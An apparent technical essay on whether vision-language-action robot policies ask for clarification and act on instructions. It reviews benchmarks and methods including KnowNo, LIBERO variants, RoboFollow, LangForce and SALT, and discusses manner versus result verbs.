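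4. The developers choose an error rate ε and find a threshold q that is high enough to cover a share 1 − ε of the scores, with a small correction for the size of the set.
5. In use, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 1 − q. If one action survives, the robot carries it out. If several survive, it asks.

If there are 99 calibration situations and ε is 0.1, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.2. For the coffee sentence, the model might give 0.55 to the blue mug, 0.35 to the white mug and 0.10 to the bag of ground coffee. Both mugs are above 0.2, so the robot asks which one the speaker means. If there were only one mug in the kitchen, the model might give it 0.92, and the robot would move it without asking.

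The guarantee assumes that the new situation comes from the same source as the 99 old ones. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the right action survives. This holds even if the model is overconfident. Such a model often gives the right action a low probability, which raises q, so more actions survive and the robot asks more often.

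But the guarantee is an average over situations like those in the calibration set, and it doesn't limit how many needless questions the robot asks. When Ivanova and colleagues repeated the original test with GPT-3.5, the robot succeeded 79 percent of the time and asked for help 80 percent of the time. On their own set of more complicated instructions, KnowNo and two related methods typically asked either almost always or almost never, whether or not the instruction was ambiguous. Having the model label its answer "certain" or "uncertain" gave more accurate predictions in most cases. These tests used GPT-4 and older or smaller models, so the results are better evidence of how poorly those models' probabilities tracked ambiguity than of a problem with the statistics.

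A robot may also ask for clarification when it actually lacks the skill to do the task. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) point out in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* that KnowNo assumes the robot can execute whichever action it chooses. In their method, the policy generates several candidate motions instead of written plans. A second network predicts what the cameras would record during each motion, and a vision-language model describes each prediction in a sentence. The same model then compares the descriptions with the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. After calibration, the robot acts if one motion remains and asks for clarification if several do. If only "none of the above" remains, it requests a demonstration to improve the policy. In ambiguous situations, this method did 30 percent better than choosing a motion without calibration.

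Newer systems also distinguish between reasons for not acting on an instruction. *CATWAY* (2026), which also uses calibrated confidence, separates ambiguous instructions from infeasible or unsafe ones. This is useful because asking a question can clear up an ambiguity but can't give the robot a missing tool.

Such a system should be more cautious when a mistake could do more harm. *Affordance-Based Disambiguation of Surgical Instructions for Collaborative Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2025) tests a related method on 60 ambiguous requests. The system resolved 35 correctly, flagged 16 as uncertain and failed on the other nine. It therefore got about one in five of the 44 requests it didn't flag wrong, an error rate that might be tolerable for coffee mugs but not for surgical instruments.

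A robot can fill some gaps in an instruction by looking around instead of asking a question. In *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language*, Ravichandran, Diller and colleagues (2026) had a four-legged robot find "the barrel with the hazardous content" in a place it had never mapped. It found the barrels under tarps, pulled the tarps off and read the signs. Over 15 tasks, its success rate was within seven percentage points of an oracle's and more than four times that of a planner that couldn't revise its plan along the way. A robot still needs to ask some questions, because it can't tell which mug somebody prefers by looking.

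### Which cup, but not which path

Clarifying questions work well when the choice is between a few named options. In Zhang, Nan and colleagues' *CIRRA* (2026), a household robot checks whether a new request identifies one of its skills and a place to use it. If not, it offers the user a short list of interpretations. Once the user has chosen a skill and a place, the system treats the instruction as complete, and the skill determines how the robot moves.

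Yuan and colleagues work more directly with movement, because their options are motions that the policy has generated. But the model chooses between sentences describing those motions, such as "The robot inserts the block into the back right hole". It cannot distinguish two motions with the same description, even if one of them passes within a centimetre of someone's face.

A robot also shouldn't ask for clarification whenever its candidate motions differ. Yuan and colleagues note that there are many good ways to grasp a cup, so a wide spread of motions doesn't mean the robot is about to fail. A robot that treated this redundancy as uncertainty would ask unnecessary questions, such as how high to hold its elbow.

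A question with four possible answers supplies at most two bits, so getting the 112 bits needed for a loosely specified arm chunk would take at least 56 questions. A robot with a decent prior needs far fewer. If it already carries mugs acceptably one time in ten, it is missing only 3.3 bits, which two questions could in principle supply.

Finding the right two questions is the harder problem. They would have to separate acceptable ways of carrying the mug from unacceptable ones, so the robot would already need to treat tilting it over the keyboard as a possible mistake. A robot that does this can usually keep the mug level without asking. The dangerous omissions are therefore often the ones the robot never asks about, because nothing in its list of options represents them.

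Questions about movement are useful when people's preferences differ. Someone at a desk may want the robot to pass behind the chair instead of reaching across in front, or may be in a hurry and willing to risk spilling a few drops. The robot can ask about either choice in a short question that the speaker can answer at once. Few people could say how many degrees of tilt they would accept, though they might be able to point or sketch a route. An answer such as "go behind me" is also a short instruction, which the policy still has to turn into a path.

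## Whether robot policies act on the words they are given

A clear answer to a robot's question is useless if the robot would have moved the same way without it. This can be hard to notice, because a robot that has learned only to put mugs next to laptops will pass any test that asks it to do so.

### When the picture gives away the task

Suppose a robot policy is trained on demonstrations from two scenes. One shows a mug and a laptop on a desk, always with the instruction "put the coffee next to the laptop". The other shows a plate by a sink, always with "put the plate in the rack". Because each scene has only one instruction, the policy can imitate every demonstration while ignoring the words. Inferring the task from the scene alone is called the vision shortcut.

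Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express the problem as a bound. With L for the instruction, A for the action and V for the image,

I(A; L | V) = H(L | V) − H(L | A, V) ≤ H(L | V)

H(L | V) is the uncertainty about the instruction, in bits, that remains after seeing the image, and I(A; L | V) is the mutual information between instruction and action given the image. In the two-scene set, H(L | V) is zero, so I(A; L | V) must be zero too. If the instruction in half of the desk demonstrations had instead been "put the mug in the drawer", and the demonstrator had done so, the desk image would leave one bit of uncertainty and the sink image none, so H(L | V) would average 0.5 bits. Since the motion reveals the instruction, I(A; L | V) would also be 0.5 bits.

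The bound describes the demonstrations and doesn't prove that a policy trained on them will ignore words. A policy can fit the original two-scene set perfectly by using the words and the picture together, the picture alone, or the words alone. The words alone are enough because "coffee" always goes with the same movement. Training on this set therefore doesn't favour the combined policy that people want.

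Much of the research uses LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, calculated that a LIBERO scene leaves an average of 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the task. Nearly all of this comes from the Goal suite, which has ten tasks in one scene (log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits). In the other suites, the scene almost always determines the task.

Lian and colleagues tested what the words contribute by training the same VLA with and without them. On 24 tasks for a simulated humanoid, the policy trained without language succeeded 44.6 percent of the time, against 47.8 percent with it. On LIBERO, the result depended on the suite:

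| LIBERO suite | Does the scene settle the task? | Success with words | Success without words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spatial | Yes | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | Yes | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | Almost always | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | No | 97.4% | 9.8% |

The 9.8 percent on Goal is about what a robot would get by picking one of the ten tasks at random. The table shows that most of these benchmarks barely require language, but a policy trained with instructions might still use them. Checking whether it does requires tests that change the instructions.

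### Changing the words

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced the instruction "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with "xxx". The robot followed nearly the same path and picked up the dressing. When they restored the instruction but put alphabet soup where the dressing had been, the robot grasped the soup. When they removed the dressing, the robot closed its gripper on air. Policies that scored above 90 percent on the standard tasks nearly always failed when the objects changed places or the task changed slightly.

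The nonsense test is limited evidence that policies ignore instructions, because "xxx" has no correct response and doing the obvious task is a reasonable guess. A negated instruction does have a correct response, which is not to do the task. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports that π0.5 still completed the task in 96.7 percent of 30 runs when the prompt was "do not" followed by the task. The change in wording did affect the network's internal activity, from which a simple classifier could identify the type of prompt with over 99 percent accuracy.

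Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, gave policies sensible new instructions in familiar scenes. Their benchmark, LIBERO-CF, has 50 such tasks, many involving objects that were new or had appeared only in the background during training. The policy π0.5 touched the object named in the instruction in 30.8 percent of runs and completed the new task in 13.2 percent. It completed the scene's training task in 60.9 percent. Another policy, OpenVLA-OFT, completed the new task in 0.4 percent of runs and the training task in 78.6 percent.

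Lack of skill explains only part of this. In one suite, Fang and colleagues kept the instructions the same but removed the object that the policies had learned to pick up there. Average success across three policies rose from 20 to 40 percent, so the familiar object had been drawing the robots away from tasks they could do.

RoboFollow, the benchmark from Guo and colleagues, separates understanding from execution more directly. Its intent score measures whether the policy targets the right object or place, and its execution score measures whether the policy completes the movement. The training scenes also make language necessary, because most allow 16 different tasks and the image alone leaves an average of 3.78 bits of uncertainty about which task is intended.

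In one scene, the objects look alike, and only phrases such as "to the left of" identify the target. On the layouts used in training, π0.5 had an intent score of 99.1 percent and its predecessor π0 had 98.2 percent. When Guo and colleagues swapped the objects' positions and kept the instruction, the intent scores fell to 45.5 percent for π0.5 and 0.0 percent for π0. After the swap, π0.5's execution score was 43.8 percent, almost the same as its intent score, so it could usually complete the movement when it chose the right object.

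These policies did use the words. π0.5's average intent score across the benchmark fell from 55.7 percent with the proper instructions to 12.3 percent with an empty one. Making language necessary in training had therefore made the policies depend on it, but they often failed to follow instructions when the layout or the combination of words was new.

*Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to cars. It starts a simulated car twice from the same situation, with two safe but opposed commands, such as turning left and going straight. A car that always turns left gets half of the commands right but never completes a pair. Each system made 384 runs, covering 64 pairs of commands in three wordings. Across the six main systems, 93.2 percent of successful runs came with a failure on the opposed command, and the best systems completed both commands in only 1.04 percent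 of pairs.

The 93.2 percent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because none of these systems completed more than 12.2 percent of individual commands. If a car understood every command but carried out only one in ten, at random, 90 percent of its successes would still lack a counterpart. A separate test on recorded driving scenes gives stronger evidence because it compares the planned paths directly. Across 441 pairs of commands, the reference paths differed by an average of 3.96 metres, while four systems' paths differed by only 0.18 to 0.36 metres, so changing the command barely changed their plans.

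Ordinary driving scores don't detect this problem. In a test of 30 pairs of commands in scenes reconstructed from real roads, the driving system Alpamayo 1.5 had a perfect safety score and scored 97 out of 100 for progress along the route, but it never completed both commands in a pair.

### When the words select a memorised routine

In September 2026, Chen, Hou and colleagues reported in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* that changed wording can alter a robot's behaviour without making it do what the words ask. They gave the robot policy π0.5 altered instructions or scenes in 381 runs and compared the robot's motion with the demonstrated tasks. The robot carried out the original task in 52 percent of runs and another task from its training in 15 percent. Including a few hybrids, 69 percent of runs followed a familiar routine. The robot did what the change required, or nearly so,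 in 27 percent of runs, and its motion was incoherent in the remaining 4 percent.

When Chen and colleagues moved the target ten centimetres, the arm followed it, so the robot wasn't replaying fixed coordinates. When they swapped two objects, it often picked up whatever was in the target's old place. In nine runs they did both, and every time the arm tracked the wrong object to its shifted position. The robot used what it saw to adjust its routine, but not to choose the right routine.

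In 200 runs, Chen and colleagues also replaced the internal state that feeds the network's action head, at every step, with one computed from another task's instruction and opening picture. The arm finished nearer the other task's object in 109 of these runs, but never completed the other task. It never finished nearer that object when they left the state alone. The experiment shows that this state influences the choice of target, but not how much of the influence comes from language, because the replacement state reflected both the other picture and the other instruction.

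*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found a similar link in a coffee-making task, where the single word "red" could trigger a learned downward movement regardless of the layout.

The same demonstrations can produce both the vision shortcut and this retrieval of routines. In the two-scene example, either the picture or the words are enough to identify the movement, so a network may learn to rely on either. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found both behaviours among six VLAs trained on LIBERO in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. They kept a scene unchanged, asked for a different object in it, and recorded where the gripper first closed. Three policies went to the location used in the scene's usual task. The other three, all from the π family, mostly went to where the newly requested object had been in training.

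π0.5 therefore followed the words in Zhang and colleagues' test, although it usually did the scene's old task in LIBERO-CF. A likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues asked for objects that had been targets in other training tasks, so the words had a memorised place to retrieve. Many of the objects in LIBERO-CF had no such place, and the policy fell back on the scene.

Both tendencies can also conflict with real understanding inside one network. After Zhang and colleagues moved an object, π0.5's attention for the object's name shifted to its new position, but the arm usually went to the old one. The instruction can reach the action head directly or after combining with the image, which helps the policy locate the named object. With both routes open, the arm reached the moved object in 29 of 200 runs. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to zero, and blocking the direct route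 raised it to 64.

The words helped the robot find the object, but they also directly steered the arm towards the place where the object used to be. With this direct effect blocked, the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 runs in the original scenes. Standard tests don't reveal the conflict because both effects send the arm to the same place.

### Making the motion depend on the words

One remedy compares what a policy would do with and without the instruction, then exaggerates the difference. Fang and colleagues call it counterfactual action guidance:

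a = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀)

Here a₀ is the action chunk from a copy of the policy that gets no language, a₁ is the one from the normal policy, and ω sets how strongly to exaggerate the difference between them. Suppose the hand would move ten centimetres left without the instruction and six with it. With ω at 1.5 it moves four centimetres left, and with ω at 3 it moves two centimetres right.

On LIBERO-CF, guiding π0.5 with a separately trained vision-only copy, with ω set to 1.5, raised its success rate from 13.2 to 21.7 percent and cut completion of the old task from 60.9 to 36.2 percent. On a real arm, average success rose by 17.2 percentage points. The method increases computation time per chunk from 80 to about 133 milliseconds, and setting ω too high makes the movements inaccurate.

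Guidance can worsen instruction following when the scene allows many tasks. Guo and colleagues tried a similar method on a RoboFollow scene with 16 tasks, and π0.5's intent score on the trained layouts fell from 93.6 to 55.9 percent with ω at only 1.2. They suggest that without an instruction the policy has no basis for choosing among the tasks, so the difference between the two predictions is mostly noise.

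Zhang and colleagues point out another weakness of guidance. Removing the whole instruction removes its good and bad effects together, so guidance exaggerates both. Their alternative separately measures the instruction's effect through the image and its direct effect, then strengthens the first and subtracts the second. On tasks with moved objects, this raised π0.5's success rate from 16.6 to 40.8 percent without further training.

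LangForce instead changes the training. Lian and colleagues use Bayes' rule to split the policy into a vision-only prior p(a | v) and a term for how well the action explains the instruction. Training rewards the log of the ratio between the full policy and the prior:

log [π(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v)] = log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

If a desk scene has two equally common instructions, a motion that fits only one of them scores one bit, because it raises the probability of that instruction from 0.5 to 1. A motion that fits both equally well scores zero. In practice, the network predicts the instruction from the image and its own summary of the action, and training rewards summaries that make the prediction easier.

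With this method, success rose from 55.2 to 66.5 percent on one simulated benchmark and from 47.8 to 52.6 percent on the humanoid tasks. A real arm picked up the requested vegetable and put it in place in 97 of 120 trials, compared with 71 for the standard policy. The method is limited when every scene has only one instruction, because p(ℓ | v) is then 1 and no motion can score above zero. Lian and colleagues therefore describe collecting more demonstrations in ambiguous scenes as the long-term solution.

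*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) proposes a related training method, which makes the network's visual features less useful for guessing the task.

*CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) expands existing recordings so that each picture comes with several instructions that require different actions. At points where a robot could have gone elsewhere, an image-and-text model writes an alternative instruction, such as "turn right at the orange table". A simple policy that has learned commands like "turn right" then generates the matching movement. In navigation tests with 27 instructions in three real environments, the added data raised the success rate by 27 percentage points, roughly doubling it. The gain was similar for a robot arm choosing among several objects.

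A few real demonstrations can also help. Fang and colleagues gave the π0.5 policy 20 demonstrations of each scene's main task and tested it on four alternative tasks. With no demonstrations of the alternatives, it succeeded in three of 40 trials. One demonstration of each raised this to eight, and two raised it to 22. With two demonstrations of each plus guidance, it succeeded in 30.

To discourage memorised routines, Chen and colleagues kept the instruction fixed and varied the scene, so that the same words required different movements. A policy trained on 400 demonstrations with a real arm in a single layout succeeded in three of 40 trials at new positions. When the 400 demonstrations were spread over four layouts, it succeeded in 30. Training on matching examples from different layouts in the same update raised this to 35. The scenes must also look different enough for the policy to tell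 which movement is right. In an early simulated version, they mirrored scenes front to back, which changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the original tasks fell from 94 to 24 percent.

Another approach removes the picture for part of the training. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, first showed that a picture can override words, using a policy trained on short movements such as raising and lowering the hand. With the usual pictures, 98 of 100 predicted movements went in the commanded direction. With pictures from recordings of the opposite movement, only 35 did, which is worse than chance.

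Lin and colleagues cut existing demonstrations into about 33,000 short segments, each with a simple description of the movement. They trained a policy first to predict the movement from only the description and the robot's joint readings, then on complete tasks with images. They tested it on a real arm that had to press one of four buttons, put a book in one of three positions on a shelf, or place a drink in one of nine cells. The scene was the same for every target, so only the words identified the right one.

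| Training before the complete tasks | Average success on the real arm |
| --- | --- |
| None | 38.3% |
| Short segments with images | 48.3% |
| Short segments without images | 81.7% |
| A mixture of both | 83.3% |

The mixture also raised average success from 69.7 to 87.5 percent on one simulated benchmark. On LIBERO, where there was less room for improvement, the best combination raised it from 92.9 to 96.3 percent. The comparison with segments that kept their images shows that the extra practice alone doesn't explain the gain. Lin and colleagues did not repeat the conflicting-picture test on the final policies, so we don't know how well those policies would handle a misleading scene.

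### Is the problem language or data?

A better language model should help if the problem is poor understanding of language. Guo and colleagues tested the image-and-text model inside π0.5 with 20 questions about the objects, colours and positions in one of their scenes, and it answered three correctly. Even when the model answered correctly, the robot did the wrong thing about half the time.

They then built a policy on a stronger model, Qwen3-VL, which answered 19 of the 20 questions correctly before robot training. The policy's intent score was only 6.3 percent when the objects changed places, compared with 67.9 percent on the trained layouts. Adding questions about images to the robot training didn't close the gap either. So weak comprehension is a problem in some policies, but a policy built on a model that understands the scene doesn't necessarily act on that understanding.

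The best evidence that the data are at fault is that small, well-chosen changes to them help so much. In Fang and colleagues' test, adding two demonstrations per alternative task raised π0.5's successes from three to 22. In Chen and colleagues' test, rearranging the layouts raised the arm's successes from three to 30 without any extra demonstrations. Neither team changed the underlying language model.

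RoboFollow seems to count against this explanation, because its training scenes already have many instructions and the policies still fail. In one scene, a gap of about 55 points remained between π0.5's intent scores on trained instructions and on new combinations of familiar words, even after the demonstrations per task were doubled from 25 to 50. LangForce didn't help there either. But Guo and colleagues did not test whether training on more layouts would help. With few layouts, a policy can still link each instruction to a memorised movement, which would explain why π0 scored zero when the objects changed places.

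The data explanation is therefore better supported for the choice of task. Training needs several instructions for each scene and several layouts for each instruction, so that neither the image nor the words alone are enough to determine the right action.

Robot policies can fail when instructions combine familiar words in new ways. In a RoboFollow scene with objects of different colours, sizes and shapes, π0.5's intent score fell from 100 to 32.4 percent when the layout stayed the same but the instructions recombined properties and actions it already knew. Chen and colleagues found that their training taught only the distinctions it included. Their policy learned to follow instructions that named new destinations, but when they asked for a different object it still picked up the bowl, because every instruction in that training suite had mentioned a bowl. More varied data might eventually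 teach policies to combine words freely. But if each distinction needs its own demonstrations, people will keep making requests that the training data don't cover.

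## Instructions about how to move

A robot that always picks up the right mug may still ignore "slowly" or "by the handle". Tests that only change which task the robot is told to do can't reveal this. The robot usually can't work out the manner from what it sees either, because a picture of the desk may suggest where the mug should go but rarely shows how the speaker wants it carried. An instruction about how to move can fail because the language has no good words for the difference that matters, or because the policy doesn't act on the words it gets.

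### Manner verbs and result verbs

English has plenty of words for manner, many of them verbs. Linguists distinguish manner verbs such as "wipe", "sweep" and "run", which specify how somebody acts, from result verbs such as "clean", "fill" and "put", which specify the outcome. Levin and Rappaport Hovav (2008) argue in *Lexicalized Manner and Result Are in Complementary Distribution* that a verb can encode manner or result in any given use, but never both.

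Their claim is about what a verb guarantees in every context, not what a listener would normally infer. Someone can say without contradiction that they just wiped a table and it is still sticky, so "wipe" doesn't guarantee a clean table. Someone who cleaned a dress may have soaked it, bleached it or said "abracadabra" over it, so "clean" doesn't guarantee any particular action.

Levin and Rappaport Hovav explain this by splitting a verb's meaning into an event structure, taken from a short list, and a root that distinguishes the verb from others like it. In the structure for "wipe", somebody acts, and the root describes how. In the structure for "clean", somebody acts and causes something to reach a state, and the root names that state. A root can fill only one position in the structure, so it can't describe both the action and the state.

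On one definition, result verbs describe a change along a single scale, such as temperature for "warm" or height for "ascend". Manner verbs usually describe a combination of changes that no single scale captures. "Waltz", for example, describes a repeating pattern of arm and leg movements in which no quantity steadily rises. One word can therefore specify a complicated movement if the listener already knows that movement.

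On this account, an instruction with a bare verb predictably leaves out either the manner or the result. Cleaning the table with a wire brush satisfies "clean the table", and wiping it but leaving it dirty satisfies "wipe the table". A phrase can add the missing information, as in "wipe the table clean" or "clean the table by wiping it". Some languages can express both manner and result in one word. Lakhota, a Native American language, attaches prefixes for the manner ("with the teeth", "by a sawing motion") to stems for the result ("shattered").

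Levin and Rappaport Hovav argue that "cut" has two uses with one kind of meaning each, although it looks like a counterexample because it seems to involve both a sharp edge and a separation. They say its basic use guarantees only the separation, because one can cut an orange with a laser beam or by dropping it onto a blade. In "she cut at the rope", the verb describes handling a blade, and the rope may stay in one piece.

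That reply works less well for "guillotine", "drown" and "electrocute". Beavers and Koontz-Garboden, in *Manner and Result in the Roots of Verbal Meaning* (2012), test for a result by adding "but nothing is different about it". The addition contradicts "Shane broke the vase" but not "Tracy wiped the floor". Verbs like "drown" behave like "break" on this test, but they also require a specific way of killing. Levin has suggested that "guillotine" may have separate manner and result uses, like "cut". Beavers and Koontz-Garboden argue instead that such verbs have a single root that carries both meanings, and they find the same in cooking verbs such as "sauté" and in "throw" and "toss". They accept that a verb never has two separate roots, one for manner and one for result.

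For a robot, what a verb entails matters more than how its meaning is packaged, and the counterexamples are convincing evidence that a verb can entail both a manner and a result. "Toss me the towel" specifies both how to move the towel and where it should go. But most everyday verbs leave either the manner or the result open, and "put" in "put the coffee next to the laptop" is a result verb that leaves the manner open.

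### How much of a verb is in the motion

In August 2026, Li and colleagues measured how much a robot's motion reveals about the verb in its instruction. They used 27,271 recordings of people steering a small arm by remote control, and extracted the main verb of each instruction. There were 17 verbs, and "move" and "put" made up 65 percent of the instructions. Without any other information, the uncertainty about the verb was 2.717 bits. They trained classifiers to predict the verb from the arm's commands, from pictures of the scene at the beginning and end, or from both.

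| What the classifier receives | Information about the verb |
| --- | --- |
| The motion | 1.260 bits |
| The visible result | 1.483 bits |
| Both | 1.542 bits |

The motion thus adds 0.059 bits of information about the verb to what the result gives (1.542 − 1.483), and the result adds 0.282 bits to what the motion gives. The remaining 1.201 bits are available from either. A policy trained on these recordings can therefore use the result alone to learn most of what distinguishes the verbs.

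About two-thirds of the 0.059 bits come from "move" and "put" rather than from manner verbs. "Sweep", a typical manner verb, supplies none, because the pictures already identify it almost perfectly. "Push" and "slide" together supply 0.008 bits. The 0.059 figure covers only the main verb, so it doesn't measure what a speaker could convey with "gently" or "round the back". It is better evidence about what operators write when they label recordings than about the limits of language.

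Li and colleagues also found that compressing the motion erases information about the verb. A classifier identified the verb from the raw commands 52.3 percent of the time, averaged over the 17 verbs. Its accuracy fell to 42.0 percent when each number was sorted into one of 256 bins, 33.6 percent with the FAST tokenizer, and 30.3 percent with a tokenizer that had learned to compress whole chunks. These tokenizers are designed to keep numerical errors small, but a small numerical change can matter greatly for the verb. For instance, pushing usually leaves the gripper open while picking up requires closing it, yet the gripper's state is only one number in seven.

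Their remedy is SALT, a tokenizer whose training includes language. It turns a chunk of eight commands into a vector, then approximates the vector by adding together seven others, one from each of seven lists of 256. The positions in the lists are the tokens, so a chunk takes 7 × 8 = 56 bits, compared with 448 bits when each of its 56 numbers has its own bin. Training minimises a sum of three penalties:

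L = L_recon + L_VQ + λL_align

The first term penalises errors in the reconstructed motion, and the second keeps the encoder's output close to vectors that the lists can express. For the third, a language model predicts the instruction from the compressed vectors for a whole recording. This term, weighted by λ, is large when the model gives the correct words a low probability. Training changes the tokenizer but not the language model, so the tokenizer learns to separate motions that people describe differently. Developers then discard the language model and train the policy as usual.

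In 96 simulated runs, a policy with SALT succeeded 71.9 percent of the time. The same design without the language penalty reached 42.7 percent, and FAST reached 31.2. SALT reproduced the motions slightly less accurately than the version without the penalty, so better reconstruction doesn't explain the gain. Many of its tokens specialised in particular verbs. For example, 98 percent of the chunks that used one token came from "flip" recordings. A token for turning also covered "lever vertical to front", an instruction that describes turning a lever without using the word.

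But the robot's tasks were to put a spoon on a towel, a carrot on a plate and an eggplant in a basket, and to stack one block on another. None of these requires moving in a particular way, so the experiment doesn't show that the policy would obey "slowly". Li and colleagues don't establish why verb-like tokens help with such tasks. Their policy was also small, with a language model of 0.5 billion parameters, and they tested it only on one dataset and in a simulator.

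### Corrections that make things worse

Park and colleagues tested instructions about how to move directly in October 2026. They ran five VLAs on four simulated tabletop tasks and collected the failures. They gave a recording of each failure to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model that accepts video, and it wrote a correction of one or two sentences. One correction was to move the gripper further right to line up with a spoon's handle before closing the gripper. The researchers checked a sample of 50 corrections and found that 44 identified the cause of the failure and all 50 could be carried out.

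The same model also wrote a reversed version of each correction, with left in place of right, the bowl of the spoon in place of the handle, and so on. The robot then started again from the same position, under one of three conditions:

| Second attempt | General models (390 failures) | Models designed to follow instructions (294 failures) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain retry with a new random seed | 28.2% | 11.2% |
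| Correction added to the instruction | 12.8% | 6.8% |
| Reversed correction added | 11.8% | 3.4% |

All five models recovered most often with the plain retry, and none showed a statistically significant difference between the right and reversed corrections. If the models had made good use of the corrections, they would have recovered most often with the right one and least often with the reversed one.

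The retry had a new random seed, while the corrected runs kept the one that had already failed, which could have favoured the retry. Park and colleagues therefore repeated the corrected runs with the new seed. Over all 684 failures, the robots recovered 10.8 percent of the time with the right correction and 10.5 percent with the reversed one, compared with 20.9 percent for the plain retry. They also tried a neutral sentence of similar length, which asked the robot to follow the instruction and succeed. With the original seed, this led to recovery in 19.7 percent of cases, so adding a sentence was not harmful in itself. The details in the corrections seem to have disturbed the motion without guiding it.

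Advice during the movement did no better. A second model monitored each run and could add a sentence every eight steps. When it intervened only after detecting a failure, the general models' average success rate went from 69.4 to 68.2 percent. When it described the next movement every time, their success rate fell to 56.5 percent. With this constant advice, the models designed to follow instructions fell further, from 62.8 to 45.8 percent. Some of the advice may have been wrong, since a fairly small model produced it from what was visible at the time.

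Park and colleagues also measured attention, the weight that a network gives to each part of its input. In one model, LangForce, the words of the correction got about as much attention as the words of the task instruction, but the right correction still had no clear advantage over the reversed one. So a lack of attention doesn't fully explain the failure.

### A sentence for each part of the movement

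Park and colleagues' explanation is that one sentence per recording teaches a policy to use words as a task label, so they wrote more sentences about the same demonstrations. Using public annotations that mark each change of subtask and each basic movement, they had a language model write an instruction for every segment, such as to move down over the spoon until the gripper closes round it. This produced 272,662 sentences for 43,771 recordings. They trained all five models on the expanded data and gave control versions the same kind of training with only the original instructions.

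They then compared the robot's path after a correction with its path after the reversed correction. A run counted as following the instruction if the hand was further in the stated direction, on average, after the original correction than after the reversed one. This was true in 84.4 percent of cases for the retrained models, 52.7 percent for the controls and 53.5 percent for the publicly released models. A robot that ignored the words would score about 50 percent. The typical difference between the two paths was 17 millimetres for the retrained models and about 2 millimetres for the others.

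This is good evidence that the words had begun to steer the motion, because neither the robots nor the demonstrations had changed. The benefit to the task was much smaller. A robot can move left on request and still miss the carrot for another reason. The retrained models recovered from 12.1 percent of failures when given the right correction, compared with 5.9 percent for the controls, but a plain retry did better, at 14.4 percent. Constant advice during the run lowered the success rate by 2.0 percentage points for the retrained models and 13.1 for the controls.

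Park and colleagues suspected that ordinary tasks obscure differences in how well models follow instructions, because a robot can often succeed however it interprets the words. They built SIMPLER-IN, a benchmark whose instructions contain a condition that can't be inferred from the image. In one task the robot has to grasp a carrot by its green end or its orange end, and in another it has to put a spoon on the near or far half of a towel. Choosing at random would satisfy either condition half the time, but among successful runs, the retrained models grasped the correct end 35.3 percent of the time and used the correct half of the towel 44.4 percent of the time.

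In the third task, transparent panels six centimetres tall stand beside a carrot, and the simulated camera doesn't show them. The instruction mentions a transparent barrier and specifies the open side from which to approach. The publicly released, control and retrained models together moved the carrot to the plate in 52 of 360 runs. In all 52, the gripper passed over a panel, so none followed the instructed path. A scripted controller could do the task, so it was physically possible.

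The training sentences help explain these failures. Of the 272,662 new sentences, 83.5 percent mention a direction of movement, but only 0.19 percent specify which side to approach an object from, and about 0.004 percent (roughly 11 sentences) identify part of an object by its colour. As with the choice of task, the models learned to respond mainly to the kinds of instruction they had seen often.

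Park and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They used a single simulated robot, one source of training data and short pick-and-place tasks. Their new sentences differ from the old ones both in describing manner and in changing during the movement, and the experiment doesn't show which difference helped. They retrained most of the models by adjusting a limited set of parameters, so fuller training might do better. The invisible barrier is more a test of obedience than a realistic scene, because a real robot can often see some trace of glass. Even so, we would expect a person who was told about a glass panel to go round it without seeing it.

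### Steps, labels and pictures

π0.7, the VLA that Ai and colleagues released in April 2026, learned from much richer descriptions. Its training data come from many robots, along with videos of people, and a recording can have several kinds of description attached:

- The overall task, such as "peel vegetables".
- The current step, such as "pick up the peeler".
- Labels for speed, quality and mistakes.
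- Subgoal images, which show how the scene should look shortly afterwards from each of several cameras.

The speed label gives the length of the whole recording, rounded to the nearest 500 control steps. At 50 steps per second, a label of 8,000 means 160 seconds and the next label up means 170. This is a manner instruction, but it specifies a measurable duration and leaves little to interpret.

A second network, a world model with 14 billion parameters, takes the current pictures and the current step and generates subgoal images showing the desired outcome. It generates new ones when the step changes or after four seconds. During training, Ai and colleagues leave out parts of the description at random so that the policy can work with any combination. Only a quarter of the examples include subgoal images. When the policy has these images, it predicts the commands mainly by working out how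 to get from one picture to the next.

Ai and colleagues tested the policy in four kitchens and two bedrooms it had never seen, using sequences of three to six instructions. It followed far more of them than its predecessors π0.5 and π0.6, and it was better at unusual requests, such as picking up the object one would use to eat soup. It also did much better than the earlier models when told to put the dishes in the trash and the trash in the bin for dishes, the opposite of all its training examples.

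The clearest evidence about step-by-step instructions comes from Ai and colleagues, who asked a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. With only that instruction, the robot made a few false starts and completed part of the task. It did much better when a person coached it through steps such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". The researchers then used the coaching sessions to train a high-level policy that issues the steps by itself. On five tasks, the resulting system roughly matched its performance with a live coach, and nobody had to steer the robot's arms to teach it.

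It is debatable how new the air fryer task was. Ai and colleagues searched the training data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some from an outside dataset. They describe these as quite different from the test. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that in the outside data an arm opens an air fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very close to loading a sweet potato. Ai and colleagues reply in general terms that generalisation consists of recombining familiar skills, and that users don't care where a skill came from. But users will care if nothing in the data closely resembles their appliance, because success rates often exceed 90 percent on familiar tasks and are between 60 and 80 percent on unfamiliar ones.

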